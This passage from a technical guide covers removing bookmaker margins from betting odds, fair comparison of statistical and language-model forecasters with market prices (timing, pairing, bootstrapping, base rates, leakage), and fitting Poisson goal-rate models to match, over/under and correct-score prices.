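|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 51.45 / 25.46 / 23.09 | 51.43 / 25.37 / 23.20 |
| Shin | 51.54 / 25.42 / 23.04 | 52.11 / 25.07 / 22.82 |
| Power | 51.58 / 25.40 / 23.02 | 52.38 / 24.93 / 22.69 |

For Germany, the methods differ by at most 0.13 percentage points at the exchange odds and 0.96 points at the bookmaker's. Shin's z is 0.4% at the exchange odds and 2.6% at the bookmaker's, although the only real difference between the two sets of odds is the margin. Both values are ordinary. Across 17,479 sets of bookmaker odds, Pitcan found a median z of 1.7% and a maximum of 6.1%.

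A difference of one percentage point can affect research conclusions. *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds* (Štrumbelj, 2016) found that normalisation, Shin's method and regression models could lead to contradictory conclusions about how uncertain matches were.

At the exchange odds, the size of Betfair's price steps limits precision more than the choice of method does. Odds between 4 and 6 move in steps of 0.1, so nobody can offer 4.35 on Italy. Moving from 4.3 to 4.4 changes the implied probability by about half a percentage point, while the choice of method changes Italy's probability by only 0.07 points.

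| Odds | Next price up | Gap in probability (points) | Gap as a share of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.9% |
| 1.93 | 1.94 | 0.27 | 0.5% |
| 4.3 | 4.4 | 0.53 | 2.3% |
| 13 | 13.5 | 0.28 | 3.7% |
| 50 | 55 | 0.18 | 9.1% |

In most active markets, the best back and lay odds are one price step apart or slightly more. The midpoint can fall between two permitted prices, so it has less rounding error than the last traded price. But neither is precise enough to show that a model and the market disagree when they differ by a tenth of a point.

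### Two newer methods

*Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) proposes one method that uses only the odds and another that also uses past results. It tests both on 90,014 football matches from 2012 to 2024, with odds from five bookmakers.

Their odds-only method lowers every inverse by the same number of standard errors. They assume that the number of bets on an outcome is proportional to its inverse odds, so the standard error √(rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)/rᵢ) simplifies to √(1 − rᵢ). The formula is then

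pᵢ = rᵢ − c√(1 − rᵢ), where c = (R − 1) / Σ√(1 − rⱼ)

The square root is close to one for a longshot and smaller for a favourite, so longshots lose more percentage points. For the bookmaker odds above, the method gives 52.6%, 24.8% and 22.5%, which is a slightly stronger correction than the power method's.

The justification is that bookmakers want the same profit whatever the result, which requires stakes in proportion to the inverse odds. Whelan cites several studies that contradict this. One found that bettors on total goals overwhelmingly backed "over 2.5", leaving bookmakers exposed to high-scoring matches. The premise therefore seems no more secure than Shin's, and neither applies to an exchange, which has no bookmaker.

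The results are more persuasive than the theory. These are the average log losses:

| Method | Bet365 | Bet&Win | Interwetten | Pinnacle | William Hill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 1.00372 | 1.00417 | 1.00575 | 1.00449 | 1.00425 |
| Shin | 1.00336 | 1.00356 | 1.00477 | 1.00432 | 1.00360 |
| Power | 1.00334 | 1.00350 | 1.00455 | 1.00431 | 1.00349 |
| Goto and colleagues | 1.00341 | 1.00349 | 1.00449 | 1.00428 | 1.00359 |

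Normalisation performed worst at every bookmaker. The new method performed best at three and the power method at two, but their scores never differed by more than 0.0001. Switching from normalisation to the best method improved the score by 0.0013 at Interwetten and only 0.0002 at Pinnacle, the low-margin bookmaker. The market beat Pitcan's Dixon–Coles model by 0.024, so the choice of method matters mainly when a model is already very close to the market.

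They also tested a variant of Shin's method that replaces the search for z with a direct formula, from *A family of solutions related to Shin's model for probability forecasts* (Kizildemir, Akin and Alkan, 2025). It scored worse than the usual version at four of the five bookmakers. Since the search takes a computer almost no time, there is little reason to prefer the variant.

The method that uses past results is a small extension of the power method:

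pᵢ = rᵢ^β / Σ rⱼ^β

β is fitted to past results, and the division makes the probabilities sum to one. A β of one gives plain normalisation, and a higher β means a stronger favourite-longshot bias. The fitted values ranged from 1.06 at Pinnacle to 1.15 at Interwetten. This method beat two standard regression models at every bookmaker.

Its scores may come from different matches than those in the table, so the size of the gain from using past results is unclear. At Bet365 it scored 1.00375, slightly worse than normalisation, which could not happen if both scores came from the matches used to fit β.

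#### The objections to Shin and power

Goto and colleagues argue that Shin's method implies less accurate odds at bookmakers with smaller margins, because fewer insiders would correct their prices. They compared log loss with the average overround for each bookmaker and season and found no significant correlation (0.07, p = 0.57).

This objection is weak. The bookmaker in Shin's model already knows the true probabilities, so the model doesn't imply that accuracy depends on insiders. The test also has little power. Judging by the p-value, it used about 60 data points, and with so few, a correlation would have to reach about 0.25 to be significant. Whelan's criticism that z measures the margin is more damaging to the theory, but it doesn't affect the formula's forecasting record.

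Their objection to the power method is stronger. If the method were right, the terms rᵢ^β would sum to one at the fitted β without being divided by their total. They summed to between 0.95 and 0.98 on average, so β was usually larger than the power method's k. The power method therefore slightly undercorrected the bias in these odds.

However, every odds-only method that corrects for favourite-longshot bias tended to predict too few draws, as did the fitted method, and the shortfall was significant at four of the five bookmakers. Normalisation had no significant error in the number of draws at any of them. This is probably because draws have long odds but less of the bias, so a correction suited to outsiders lowers their probability too much. Goto and colleagues suggest a separate exponent for draws but haven't tested it. The error is worth checking for when fitting a goal-scoring model to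 bookmaker odds, because it will affect the fitted scoring rates.

### A test on individual matches

Average log loss can show that one method is better, but not whether its probabilities are biased. *Betting market efficiency and prediction in binary choice models* (Koning and Zijm, 2022) tested for bias using Bet365's home-win odds for 6,840 matches each from the Premier League and Spain's La Liga. It regressed whether the home team won on the log-odds of the implied probability. Unbiased probabilities would give an intercept of zero and a slope of one.

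| League and method | Intercept | Slope | p-value for no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premier League, normalisation | 0.068 | 1.021 | 0.050 |
| Premier League, Shin | 0.038 | 0.975 | 0.219 |
| La Liga, normalisation | 0.115 | 1.094 | below 0.001 |
| La Liga, Shin | 0.074 | 1.028 | 0.038 |

An intercept of 0.068 means a home side given a 50% chance won about 51.7% of the time. Shin's method brought the intercept closer to zero in both leagues.

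At the 1% significance level they used, the simple test rejected only normalisation in La Liga. They then added the home team's recent form and whether the match was at a weekend. In the Premier League, the expanded test rejected normalisation (p = 0.007) but not Shin's method (p = 0.035), and they concluded that Shin's probabilities were unbiased there. At a 5% level, the test would have rejected both, so it is safer to conclude only that Shin's method left less bias.

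For La Liga, they also fitted a flexible curve, which lets the bias differ between favourites and outsiders. Using this curve, they rejected both methods (p = 0.003 for Shin). Strong home favourites won more often than even Shin's probabilities implied, while the probabilities for unlikely home winners were close to correct. A single formula can miss a bias that affects only one end of the odds range, and it may work in one league but fail in another.

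### Why longshots need the most care

An error of one percentage point matters much more for an event with a 5% chance than for one with a 50% chance. In Whelan's example, an outcome has a 10% chance but its back odds imply 11%. People who back it lose about 9% of their stakes on average. Those on the other side need to win 89% of the time to break even and actually win 90%, so they gain only about 1%.

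The methods for removing a margin also differ most for longshots. In a one-sided match with bookmaker odds of 1.20, 7.0 and 13, and so an overround of 1.053, the outsider's chance is 7.3% by normalisation, 6.3% by Shin's method, 6.1% by the power method and 5.5% by Goto and colleagues' odds-only method. The highest figure is a third larger than the lowest.

If the outsider wins, the log loss is 2.62 under normalisation and 2.91 under the odds-only method, a difference of 0.29. The methods would differ by only 0.03 after an Italy win at the bookmaker odds above. Over 280 matches, one such upset shifts the difference between the methods' average log losses by 0.001, nearly as much as the largest gain from changing methods in the 90,014-match test. A small sample therefore can't show which method is best for longshots.

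The odds-only method has a further problem at extreme prices, because it subtracts almost the same amount from every longshot. With a margin like this one, odds beyond about 40 would give a negative probability. Goto and colleagues switch to normalisation when that happens, as it did in fewer than 0.1% of their matches. But a longshot just short of the limit still gets a probability close to zero, which produces a very large log loss if it wins. The method is therefore poorly suited to exact-score markets, which have many outcomes at such long odds.

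Late in-play prices on an exchange need a different correction. Shin's method, the power method and the odds-only method all infer the bias from the overround, so they change almost nothing when the inverse odds already sum to nearly one. Yet near the end of matches, people who backed the least likely outcomes on Betfair lost about 70% of their stakes. Fitting β to past results can correct such a bias even when there is no margin to remove. Losses of that size imply that a quoted 5% should be 1.5%. In a market with two outcomes, that correction would require a β of about 1.4, far above the values fitted to bookmakers' pre-match odds.

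## Setting up a fair comparison between a model and the market

The setup can make a comparison between a model and a market unfair. For example, the price may reflect news that was unavailable to the model, or the model may have had access to the price. Each of the five steps below prevents one kind of error.

### Step 1: Match the information times

The market price should come from the same moment as the model's forecast, because the later of the two can reflect news that the earlier one could not.

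Comparing a model's forecast with an older market price can hide most of the difference between them. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, tested language models on questions from Polymarket and Kalshi. They saved web search results every two days while the questions were open and later had the models forecast from them. With the last results saved before each event, GPT-5.6 Terra had a Brier score of 0.217 over 144 questions, while the market price at that point scored 0.176. The price from the start of collection scored 0.215, so a comparison with that older price would have shown the model and the market as nearly equal.

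In pre-match football, the mismatch in information usually favours the market. Pitcan refitted his Dixon–Coles model every two weeks and compared it with closing odds where he had them. For some matches, the model's newest data were almost two weeks old, while the odds reflected the latest team news. He acknowledges that team news explains some of the market's lead of 0.0067 in RPS. His comparison shows which forecast was better at kick-off, but not how much of the lead came from using the same information better.

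#### Prices during a match

In-play prices can lag behind the match, so Clegg and colleagues compared their model's forecast at each minute with Betfair's price two minutes later. Their match events and prices were timed by separate clocks, each accurate only to the minute, and Betfair suspends betting after each goal. The last traded price may therefore still reflect the old score when the model already has the new one. In 100 earlier matches, Betfair's price had reacted to 97% of goals after one minute and 99% after two.

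The researchers point out that the shift favours the market. A match has about three goals in roughly 99 minutes, so about 6% of the forecasts come in the two minutes before a goal. In those cases, the later price can reflect a goal that the model could not have known about.

Shifting the prices improved Betfair's RPS from 0.1320 to 0.1281. The model scored 0.1325, so the market's lead grew from 0.0005 to 0.0044. The 95% interval for the larger lead is 0.0026 to 0.0062. If the interval for the smaller lead were equally wide, it would include zero.

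The fair figure is probably somewhere between the results with and without the shift. The unshifted comparison penalizes the market for out-of-date prices that nobody could still trade at, while the shifted one uses market prices from up to two minutes after the model's forecast.

Alternatively, the comparison can use the price from the same minute as the forecast and leave out the first two minutes after each goal. Leaving out the minutes before a goal would unfairly favour forecasters who underestimate the chance of a goal.

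At kick-off, Clegg and colleagues used the last price traded before the match. The market and the models fitted to its prices therefore had the same information, so the comparison needs no shift.

#### Language models and the training cutoff

A language model that cannot search the web has only the information in its training data, which ends at a cutoff date. A market's closing price may reflect months of later news. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) therefore looked up the market price at each model's cutoff. He tested 15 models on questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market.

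Over 208 questions, the average of the models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, compared with 0.098 for the final market price. The price at the latest cutoff, August 2025, scored 0.132, so later news accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. Each model also did worse than the price at its own cutoff.

Some of these comparisons are less informative because many questions had closed before the later cutoffs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoff was August 2025, 156 of the 208 questions had already closed. The "price at the cutoff" for those questions is the last price before they closed, when the answer may have been almost certain. Comparing the model with that price tests its memory as much as its forecasting.

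GPT-5.4 provides a cleaner test because only 27 questions had closed by its September 2024 cutoff. It scored 0.347 and the market scored 0.204. The best design would use only questions that opened before the cutoff and closed after it.

When a market had no bets before a model's cutoff, Douven used its opening price, which is 50% unless the market's creator changes it. This affected about 26% of questions for the four models with the earliest cutoffs and 6% at the latest cutoff. If the market opened after the cutoff, its creator could have used newer information. When he excluded these questions, every model still did worse than the market, with Brier scores 1.40 to 2.68 times as high.

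Stated cutoffs can also be wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When told that its cutoff was November, the model described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. The researchers note that it could have guessed the date, because news reports had already discussed a possible visit. They recommend treating the model's release date as the upper limit on what it knows. Comparing the model with the market price at both the stated cutoff and the release date would give a range. The first comparison may favour the model, and the second probably favours the market.

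### Step 2: Score the same events in pairs

Some matches are harder to predict than others, and an upset gives almost every forecaster a bad score. Comparing forecasters on different matches can therefore mistake an easier set of matches for greater skill. Even on the same matches, comparing two separate averages wastes information. It is better to calculate the difference for each match i,

dᵢ = model's score on match i − market's score on match i

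and then average the differences. With a score where lower is better, a positive average means that the market did better.

Pitcan's results show how much pairing helps. The 95% intervals for the market's RPS (0.1856 to 0.1957) and the model's (0.1921 to 0.2024) overlap, but the interval for the paired difference was 0.0046 to 0.0088, well above zero. If the two scores had come from separate sets of matches, the interval for their difference would have been about 3.4 times as wide, and matching the paired precision would have taken about twelve times as many matches.

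A model and the market should be compared only on events for which both have a usable forecast. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six language models a set of resolved Polymarket questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave usable answers to only 1,152 of the 1,502 most recent questions. The questions a model fails to answer are unlikely to be a random selection, so the researchers compared each pair of models only on questions both had answered. They did not fill the gaps with 50% or the model's average forecast, because either could bias the result. Similarly, if a quiet market has no recent trade, the model's forecast for that event should be left out and the number of exclusions reported.

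### Step 3: Resample whole matches

Clegg and colleagues scored 27,710 forecasts from only 280 matches. Forecasts made at minutes 60 and 61 of a match share the same final result and usually the same current score. Treating forecasts from the same match as independent evidence would make the results look much more certain than they are.

The researchers avoided this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Applied to a paired comparison, it works as follows:

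1. Draw 280 matches at random from the original 280, allowing the same match to appear more than once.
2. Keep every minute of each match drawn, and calculate the average difference between the model and the market.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the differences within each match were identical, treating the minutes as independent would make the interval about ten times too narrow. The real error would be smaller because the differences vary during a match, but resampling whole matches avoids having to guess the size of that error.

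The same problem arises when a language model forecasts one question several times. Tao and colleagues averaged the scores for each question, then resampled whole questions. They also included at most one question per real-world event, since markets on the winner and the total score of the same game would not be independent evidence.

Separate matches may not be fully independent either, because a model that overrates one club can repeat the error all season. A simple check is to compare the model and the market in each season separately. In Pitcan's data, the market beat the model in all seven test seasons, by 0.0044 to 0.0101 in RPS, so the result does not depend on one unusual year.

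### Step 4: Use the base rate as the floor

A model should at least beat the base rate. Uniform guessing is too easy a target.

In a 2018 study of Serie A, Pitcan overstated a classifier's skill by comparing its 53.0% accuracy with the 33% expected from random guessing. The home side won 44.1% of matches in the nineteen seasons covered by his later data, so always predicting a home win would beat random guessing by eleven percentage points. He puts the overstatement at about seven points, because a base-rate forecaster was right 40.6% of the time in the seven seasons he used for testing.

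The 2018 study also reported how accurately each of four classifiers predicted whether the away side would win. The best classifier was 72.9% accurate. Away wins made up only 27.5% of those matches, so never predicting an away win would have been 72.5% accurate. The other three classifiers did worse than this baseline.

Base rates can change. Home wins in Serie A fell from 47.5% of matches in 2007–13 to 40.2% in 2023–26. The floor should therefore use only results from before the forecast match, preferably recent ones.

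The same problem occurs with yes-or-no questions. A constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, but on Li and colleagues' recent Polymarket questions, a constant forecast at the base rate scored 0.216. The language model Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.234, which is worse than the base-rate forecast, though the model would seem to have some skill if compared only with 50%. The researchers calculated the base rate from the questions they were scoring, so the base-rate forecast benefited slightly from hindsight.

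With both a floor and a market score, a modeller can calculate how much of the distance between them the model covers. Measured by RPS, Pitcan's model covered about 84% of the distance from the base rate (0.2318) to the market (0.1905). This percentage is easier to interpret than the remaining 0.0067 gap alone, but it doesn't show whether the model contains any information that is missing from the market price.

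### Step 5: Keep the price out of the model, or say that it is in

A model that uses the market's price can score close to the market by copying that price. In a 2018 study, Pitcan gave his classifiers Bet365's odds and then compared their accuracy with the betting market's. The best classifier scored 53.0%, and he presented this as a good result against the market's 55.3%. He also reported that the odds made little difference to the predictions and concluded they were uninformative.

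His later correction reverses this interpretation. The classifiers had the odds as inputs, so they could have come close to the market by choosing the outcome with the shortest odds. Since they did worse, they must have been losing information they already had. In the new study, he kept the odds out of the Dixon–Coles model, which made the comparison with the market meaningful.

A modeller can legitimately use market prices if they disclose it and test what the model adds. Clegg and colleagues fitted their model to Betfair's prices at kick-off, when its ranked probability score (RPS) was 0.2008 and Betfair's was 0.2012. A model fitted successfully to those prices should score about the same as they do, so the near-tie is not evidence of forecasting skill. The real test was how well the model updated the prices during the match.

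#### Checking for leaks

Future results, like prices, can leak into a model. To check for this, people who had not written Pitcan's code audited it and planted a one-line error in the part that separates past matches from future ones. The model's RPS improved by 0.0123, almost twice the market's true lead, to about 0.185, and the model appeared to beat the market.

The auditors also found that one of the leak tests passed even when the code was deliberately leaky. A modeller should therefore plant a leak and confirm that the tests detect it. An unexpected win over closing prices is also a good reason to check the dates of the data before announcing the result.

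Web searches can also reveal outcomes to a language model. After 60 questions had closed, Tao and colleagues repeated their original searches, asking for pages published before the forecast date. Despite this filter, results from the search service Exa practically revealed the answer to 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 using these results, compared with 0.224 using results saved from another search service while the questions were open.

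Search results can also contain the market's price. Tao and colleagues hid any result that showed it, which was 6.5% of all results. In a separate trading experiment, they let Gemini see the price, which removed most of its disadvantage against the market. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's, because the model moved its forecasts only about halfway towards the price.

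Hiding search results may not be enough, because prices and traders' arguments can also be in the training data. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a Manifold market on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. A model trained on those pages could repeat the crowd's forecast without any search.

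When some leakage remains, it may be possible to calculate the most it could have changed the result. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, scored language models on how closely their forecasts matched Polymarket prices. He checked the 1,024 news summaries he had given the models and found that eight contained the current price or one close to it. Four of these were among the 512 summaries behind his main result. His scoring rule capped the penalty for each question at 5, so those four summaries could change the difference between two models' average scores by at most 5 × 4/512, or about 0.04. The actual difference was 0.2 to 0.3, too large for the leak to explain.

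### Forecasters that could read the odds

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked four language-model agents to forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. About 24 hours before each match, every agent received the same instructions and searched the web, where it could look up the market's odds. It then gave probabilities for the three possible results and chose a virtual bet. The researchers compared these probabilities with bookmakers' odds after removing the margin. They scored knockout matches on the result after 90 minutes, as the odds did.

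| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss | Brier score, group stage | Brier score, knockout stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.806 | 0.489 | 0.428 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.4729 | 0.814 | 0.493 | 0.429 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.820 | 0.485 | 0.477 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | 0.803 | 0.491 | 0.425 |
| Bookmakers' odds | 0.4688 | 0.807 | 0.486 | 0.431 |

The paper's conclusion that no agent beat the market holds for the overall Brier score but not for log loss, on which Grok and Claude both did slightly better than the odds. The paper also states that the market had the best Brier score in both stages, but its own figures show Gemini narrowly ahead of the market in the group stage and the other three agents ahead in the knockout stage.

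None of these differences is large enough to settle the order, and the study gives no intervals for the paired differences. Over all 104 matches, the odds' lead over Claude adds up to only 0.18 Brier points. Suppose an agent gives a favourite a 60% chance, the draw 23% and the outsider 17%, while the odds imply 55%, 25% and 20%. If the favourite wins instead of the outsider, the agent's total improves by 0.16 relative to the odds, so one changed result could erase almost the entire lead.

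The timing of the odds is another problem. For the knockout stage, the researchers used bookmakers' opening lines, the first prices published, which they took from match previews. The agents could use any news or price changes between the opening line and their own forecast, which may have helped three of them beat the odds at that stage. A closing price would have given the market the advantage instead, because it would have included another day of news. The fair benchmark would have been Betfair's price at the moment each agent answered.

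The researchers call the benchmark contamination-free because the matches took place after the models were trained, so the models could not have memorised the results. However, the models could still find the odds online. The agents' probabilities for a win by the first-named team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by the odds, and all four agents chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches. Claude mentioned the betting market in every forecast, and ChatGPT did so in 92%.

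These figures suggest that the agents relied heavily on the odds, but they do not prove it. Two good forecasters working separately would also agree about most matches, especially in a tournament with many clear favourites. Gemini mentioned the market in only 12% of its forecasts, yet its probabilities followed the odds closely. It may have reached similar conclusions from information about the teams, or used the odds without mentioning them.

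Running a second set of agents with all odds and betting previews removed from their search results would help to separate these explanations. If these agents still scored close to the market, that would be evidence of forecasting ability. The published results show only that agents that could look up the odds made forecasts about as accurate as the odds.

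## Fitting a model's parameters to market prices

A goal-scoring model turns a few parameters, such as each team's expected number of goals, into a probability for every result. Market fitting works backwards from prices to parameters. The fitted model can then give probabilities for outcomes the market doesn't quote, or update the probabilities implied by pre-match prices as a match develops.

### A goal model with two rates

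The simplest goal model has two parameters, the expected goals of the home team (λ) and of the away team (μ). It assumes that each team scores at a constant rate and that neither team's goals affect the other's, so each team's total follows a Poisson distribution. The probability that the match ends i–j is

P(i, j) = (e^(−λ) λ^i / i!) × (e^(−μ) μ^j / j!)

Adding up scores gives the probabilities for the 1X2 market:

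Home win = sum of P(i, j) over all scores with i > j

Draw = P(0, 0) + P(1, 1) + P(2, 2) + …

Away win = sum of P(i, j) over all scores with i < j

The total number of goals is also Poisson, with mean s = λ + μ, so the over/under market depends only on the sum of the two rates:

Over 2.5 goals = 1 − e^(−s) (1 + s + s²/2)

During a match, the modeller multiplies both teams' scoring rates by the fraction of the match remaining and adds the simulated or calculated goals to the current score.

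Two teams' goals in a match are not quite independent, but assuming that they are makes forecasts of the result only slightly worse. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) used the same expected goals in an independent Poisson model and in the Dixon–Coles version, which adjusts the probabilities of low scores. The adjustment improved the average loss on club matches by only 0.00026. It can matter more when the expected goals have to be inferred from prices.

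### Can match odds fix both rates?

The difference between the two rates mainly determines which team is the favourite, while their sum determines how many goals to expect. The 1X2 probabilities depend strongly on the difference and only weakly on the sum. For two equal teams, a small change in both rates has these effects:

| Expected goals per team | Each team's chance of winning | Draw | Over 2.5 goals |
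|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 36.8% | 26.4% | 48.2% |
| 1.2 | 36.2% | 27.7% | 43.0% |

The probability of over 2.5 goals falls by 5.1 percentage points, but the probability of a draw rises by only 1.3. An error of one percentage point in the draw probability therefore shifts the fitted total by about 0.17 goals, compared with 0.04 for the same error in the over 2.5 probability.

Clegg and colleagues make the stronger claim that match-outcome probabilities are consistent with many combinations of scoring rates, and that over/under prices make the solution unique. This is not literally true for the Poisson model, which they fit as one of their benchmarks.

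To see why, let D(k) be the probability that the home team wins by exactly k goals, with negative k for an away win. Raising the home rate by a tiny amount ε is like giving the home team an extra goal with probability ε. That goal turns a draw into a home win, so the home-win probability rises by εD(0). It also turns a one-goal away win into a draw, so the away-win probability falls by εD(−1). Raising the away rate by δ lowers the home-win probability by δD(1) and raises the away-win probability by δD(0).

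Now raise both rates so that the home-win probability stays the same, which requires δ = εD(0)/D(1). The away-win probability changes by

ε [D(0)² − D(1)D(−1)] / D(1)

With independent Poisson goals, D(0)² is always larger than D(1)D(−1), so this change is positive. Two different pairs of rates with the same home-win probability must therefore have different away-win probabilities, so only one pair can match both probabilities.

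Normalising the Betfair back odds for Germany–Italy used earlier gives probabilities of 51.4% for a Germany win, 25.5% for a draw and 23.1% for an Italy win. The only scoring rates that reproduce these probabilities are 1.56 goals for Germany and 0.95 for Italy, a total of 2.51. The total would be 2.48 if Italy's odds were 4.4 instead of 4.3, and 2.55 if the draw's odds were 3.95 instead of 3.9. If the model is right, clean exchange prices can therefore fix the total to within a few hundredths of a goal.

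The model's own errors are a greater danger. Feng, Polson and Xu (2016), in *The Market for English Premier League (EPL) Odds*, fitted a two-rate model to Ladbrokes' odds for 18 matches and found that it gave draws too little probability. Suppose the model underestimates the probability of a draw by 1.3 percentage points when its scoring rates are correct. A fit to 1X2 prices alone would compensate by cutting both rates from 1.3 to 1.2 goals, and its probability of over 2.5 goals would then be five points too low. Errors in converting prices to probabilities also matter, since the corrections for favourite-longshot bias that left draw probabilities too low when applied to bookmakers' odds would raise the fitted total of goals.

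Simulation adds another error. Clegg and colleagues' main model has no simple formulas for its probabilities, so they estimate them from 10,000 simulated matches. A draw probability of 26.4% then has a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points, equivalent to 0.07 goals in the fitted total. The probability of over 2.5 goals has a slightly larger standard error, 0.50 points, but this is equivalent to only 0.02 goals. Their claim is therefore too strong mathematically, but they were right to use over/under prices.

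#### Matches with a large lead

Match odds become nearly useless for fitting once one team is far ahead. If one of the two equal teams leads 3–0 with a third of the match left, its probability of winning is 99.3% when each team's full-match rate is 1.3, and 99.4% when the rates are 1.2. At that score, a bet on over 3.5 goals wins if there is at least one more goal, and the probability of that differs by nearly three points between the two cases (58.0% against 55.1%).

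Divos, del Bano Rollin and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Neutral Pricing and Hedging of In-Play Football Bets*, give a general rule that explains this. A price's sensitivity to a team's scoring rate equals the time left multiplied by how much the price would jump if that team scored. A fourth goal barely changes the leader's chance of winning, so the price of a win contains almost no information about the rates.

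They recommend hedging in such matches with bets on which team scores next, because those prices still jump at every goal. The same property makes the prices useful for fitting. If the home team scores next with probability a and the away team with probability b, the expected number of goals left is −ln(1 − a − b), divided between the home and away teams in the ratio a to b. If both probabilities are 29%, the prices imply about 0.87 more goals.

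### Two ways to measure the misfit

When there are more prices than parameters, no pair of rates will reproduce every price exactly, so the modeller has to choose a measure of total misfit and minimise it.

Clegg and colleagues use eight prices for each match, the three results and the over/under lines at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 goals. Their main model lets the chance of a goal depend on the time since the last one, and its two parameters are the logarithms of each team's expected time to score. The fit works as follows:

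1. Convert the last prices traded before kick-off into probabilities.
2. Start from the parameter values estimated from past results.
3. Simulate 10,000 matches and record how often each of the eight outcomes occurs.
4. Subtract the market probability from each simulated frequency, square the differences and add them up.
5. Try new parameter values, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the sum stops falling.

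They choose the new values with Powell's method, which searches along one direction at a time and needs no derivatives. They reuse the same random numbers for every trial so that one pair of parameters doesn't look better than another only because of chance differences in the simulated matches. For a plain Poisson model, the formulas above replace the simulation.

Divos and colleagues instead measure each error against the gap between the best buying and selling prices. If mᵢ is the midpoint for bet i, qᵢ the model's probability and hᵢ half the gap between the two prices, they minimise

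R = √[ (1/n) Σ ((mᵢ − qᵢ) / hᵢ)² ]

An R of 1 means the model's prices are typically as far from the midpoint as the quotes are. Both rates are refit every minute, without using the previous minute's estimates.

A narrow gap usually indicates a more precise price, so this measure requires the model to match that price more closely. It also gives the misfit a natural scale, since a model price between the two quotes doesn't clearly disagree with the market. But at long odds, the gap can be narrow in percentage points even when the price is imprecise. One price step is 0.53 points at odds of 4.3 and 0.18 at odds of 50. If both markets are quoted one step apart, the same error in points counts more than eight times as much at odds of 50. An objective that includes many exact scores could then depend heavily on long-odds prices, which are the most likely to be biased.

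Clegg and colleagues' measure requires only last traded prices, which Betfair provides free. It gives rare scores little influence, because errors in small probabilities are usually small in percentage points. But it treats an old or thinly traded price like any other.

When both teams have a scoring rate of 1.3, the five goal lines account for 97% of the objective's curvature with respect to total goals, and the match odds account for all of its curvature with respect to the difference between the teams. This division is sensible, but an error shared by the goal lines will distort the fitted total and barely affect the fitted difference. A modeller who cares most about match results could give the three result probabilities more weight.

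With a full order book, a reasonable compromise is to use the spread weighting and set a minimum value for hᵢ, so that no longshot can dominate the fit. Fitting the same match with both measures is also a quick check on the model. If the two sets of rates differ noticeably, the model cannot reproduce all the prices.

#### How one longshot can change the fit

Feng and colleagues used a third method, and their worked example shows the danger of relying on rare scores. They converted Ladbrokes' correct-score odds into probabilities, summed these by winning margin, and calculated the margin's mean and variance. In the Poisson model, the mean is λ − μ and the variance is λ + μ, so the two equations can be solved for both rates.

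For Everton against West Ham in March 2016, they obtained expected goals of 2.33 and 1.44, a total of about 3.8 in a league where matches average about three. Averaging each team's goals over the probabilities implied by their own table of odds gives 2.04 and 1.09, a much lower total of 3.14.

Part of the difference appears to come from a single entry. The table lists a 5–1 West Ham win at 350/1, but the published probabilities and rates match a calculation that used 50/1. At 350/1, the same method gives a total of 3.53 goals. The variance squares each margin's distance from the mean, so one wrong price on a four-goal win added a quarter of a goal to the total.

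Most of what remains probably comes from the bookmaker's margin. The inverse odds in the table sum to about 1.43, and Feng and colleagues removed the excess by scaling every probability by the same factor. The earlier evidence on exact scores showed that bookmakers tend to overstate the chances of rare scores, and equal scaling leaves that bias in place.

The inflated total also exaggerates how much the model underestimates draws. At Feng and colleagues' rates, the model gives a draw a probability of 19.5%, compared with 21.9% from the odds. At rates of 2.04 and 1.09, it gives 21.0%, which more than halves the shortfall. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a parameter that raises the draw probability, but a modeller should first check that the fitted total agrees with the over/under market.

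### Thirty-one prices and two rates

Divos and colleagues tested the Poisson model on ten matches from Euro 2012. At each minute, they fitted the two rates to 31 Betfair quotes from the match-result, over/under and correct-score markets. The misfit R averaged 1.57, with match averages ranging from 1.18 for Portugal against the Netherlands to 2.21 for Spain against Italy.

They describe these figures as multiples of the bid–ask spread, but their formula divides by half the spread. By that formula, 1.57 means an error of about four fifths of the full spread, measured from the midpoint, which is still outside the quotes. For a price quoted as tightly as Italy's 4.3 and 4.4, that would be about 0.4 percentage points.

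This is a close fit for two parameters, but it would be more remarkable if the 31 quotes didn't constrain one another. Divos and colleagues call them independent. The probability of a draw, for example, has to equal the combined probability of 0–0, 1–1 and the other level scores, or traders could profit from the difference. Some of the people setting the prices may also use Poisson models, in which case the fit partly measures how similar their models are to this one.

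#### Rates that will not stay constant

The model assumes that each team's scoring rate is constant throughout the match. When Divos and colleagues refitted it every minute, the combined rate rose in all ten matches. Its logarithm increased by an average of 0.55 over 90 minutes, which corresponds to a 73% rise in the rate.

Some movements in fitted rates clearly reflect news. In the match Feng and colleagues studied, Everton had a player sent off after 34 minutes. Between the 30th and 40th minutes, Everton's fitted full-match rate fell from 2.46 to 1.89 and West Ham's rose from 1.85 to 2.17.

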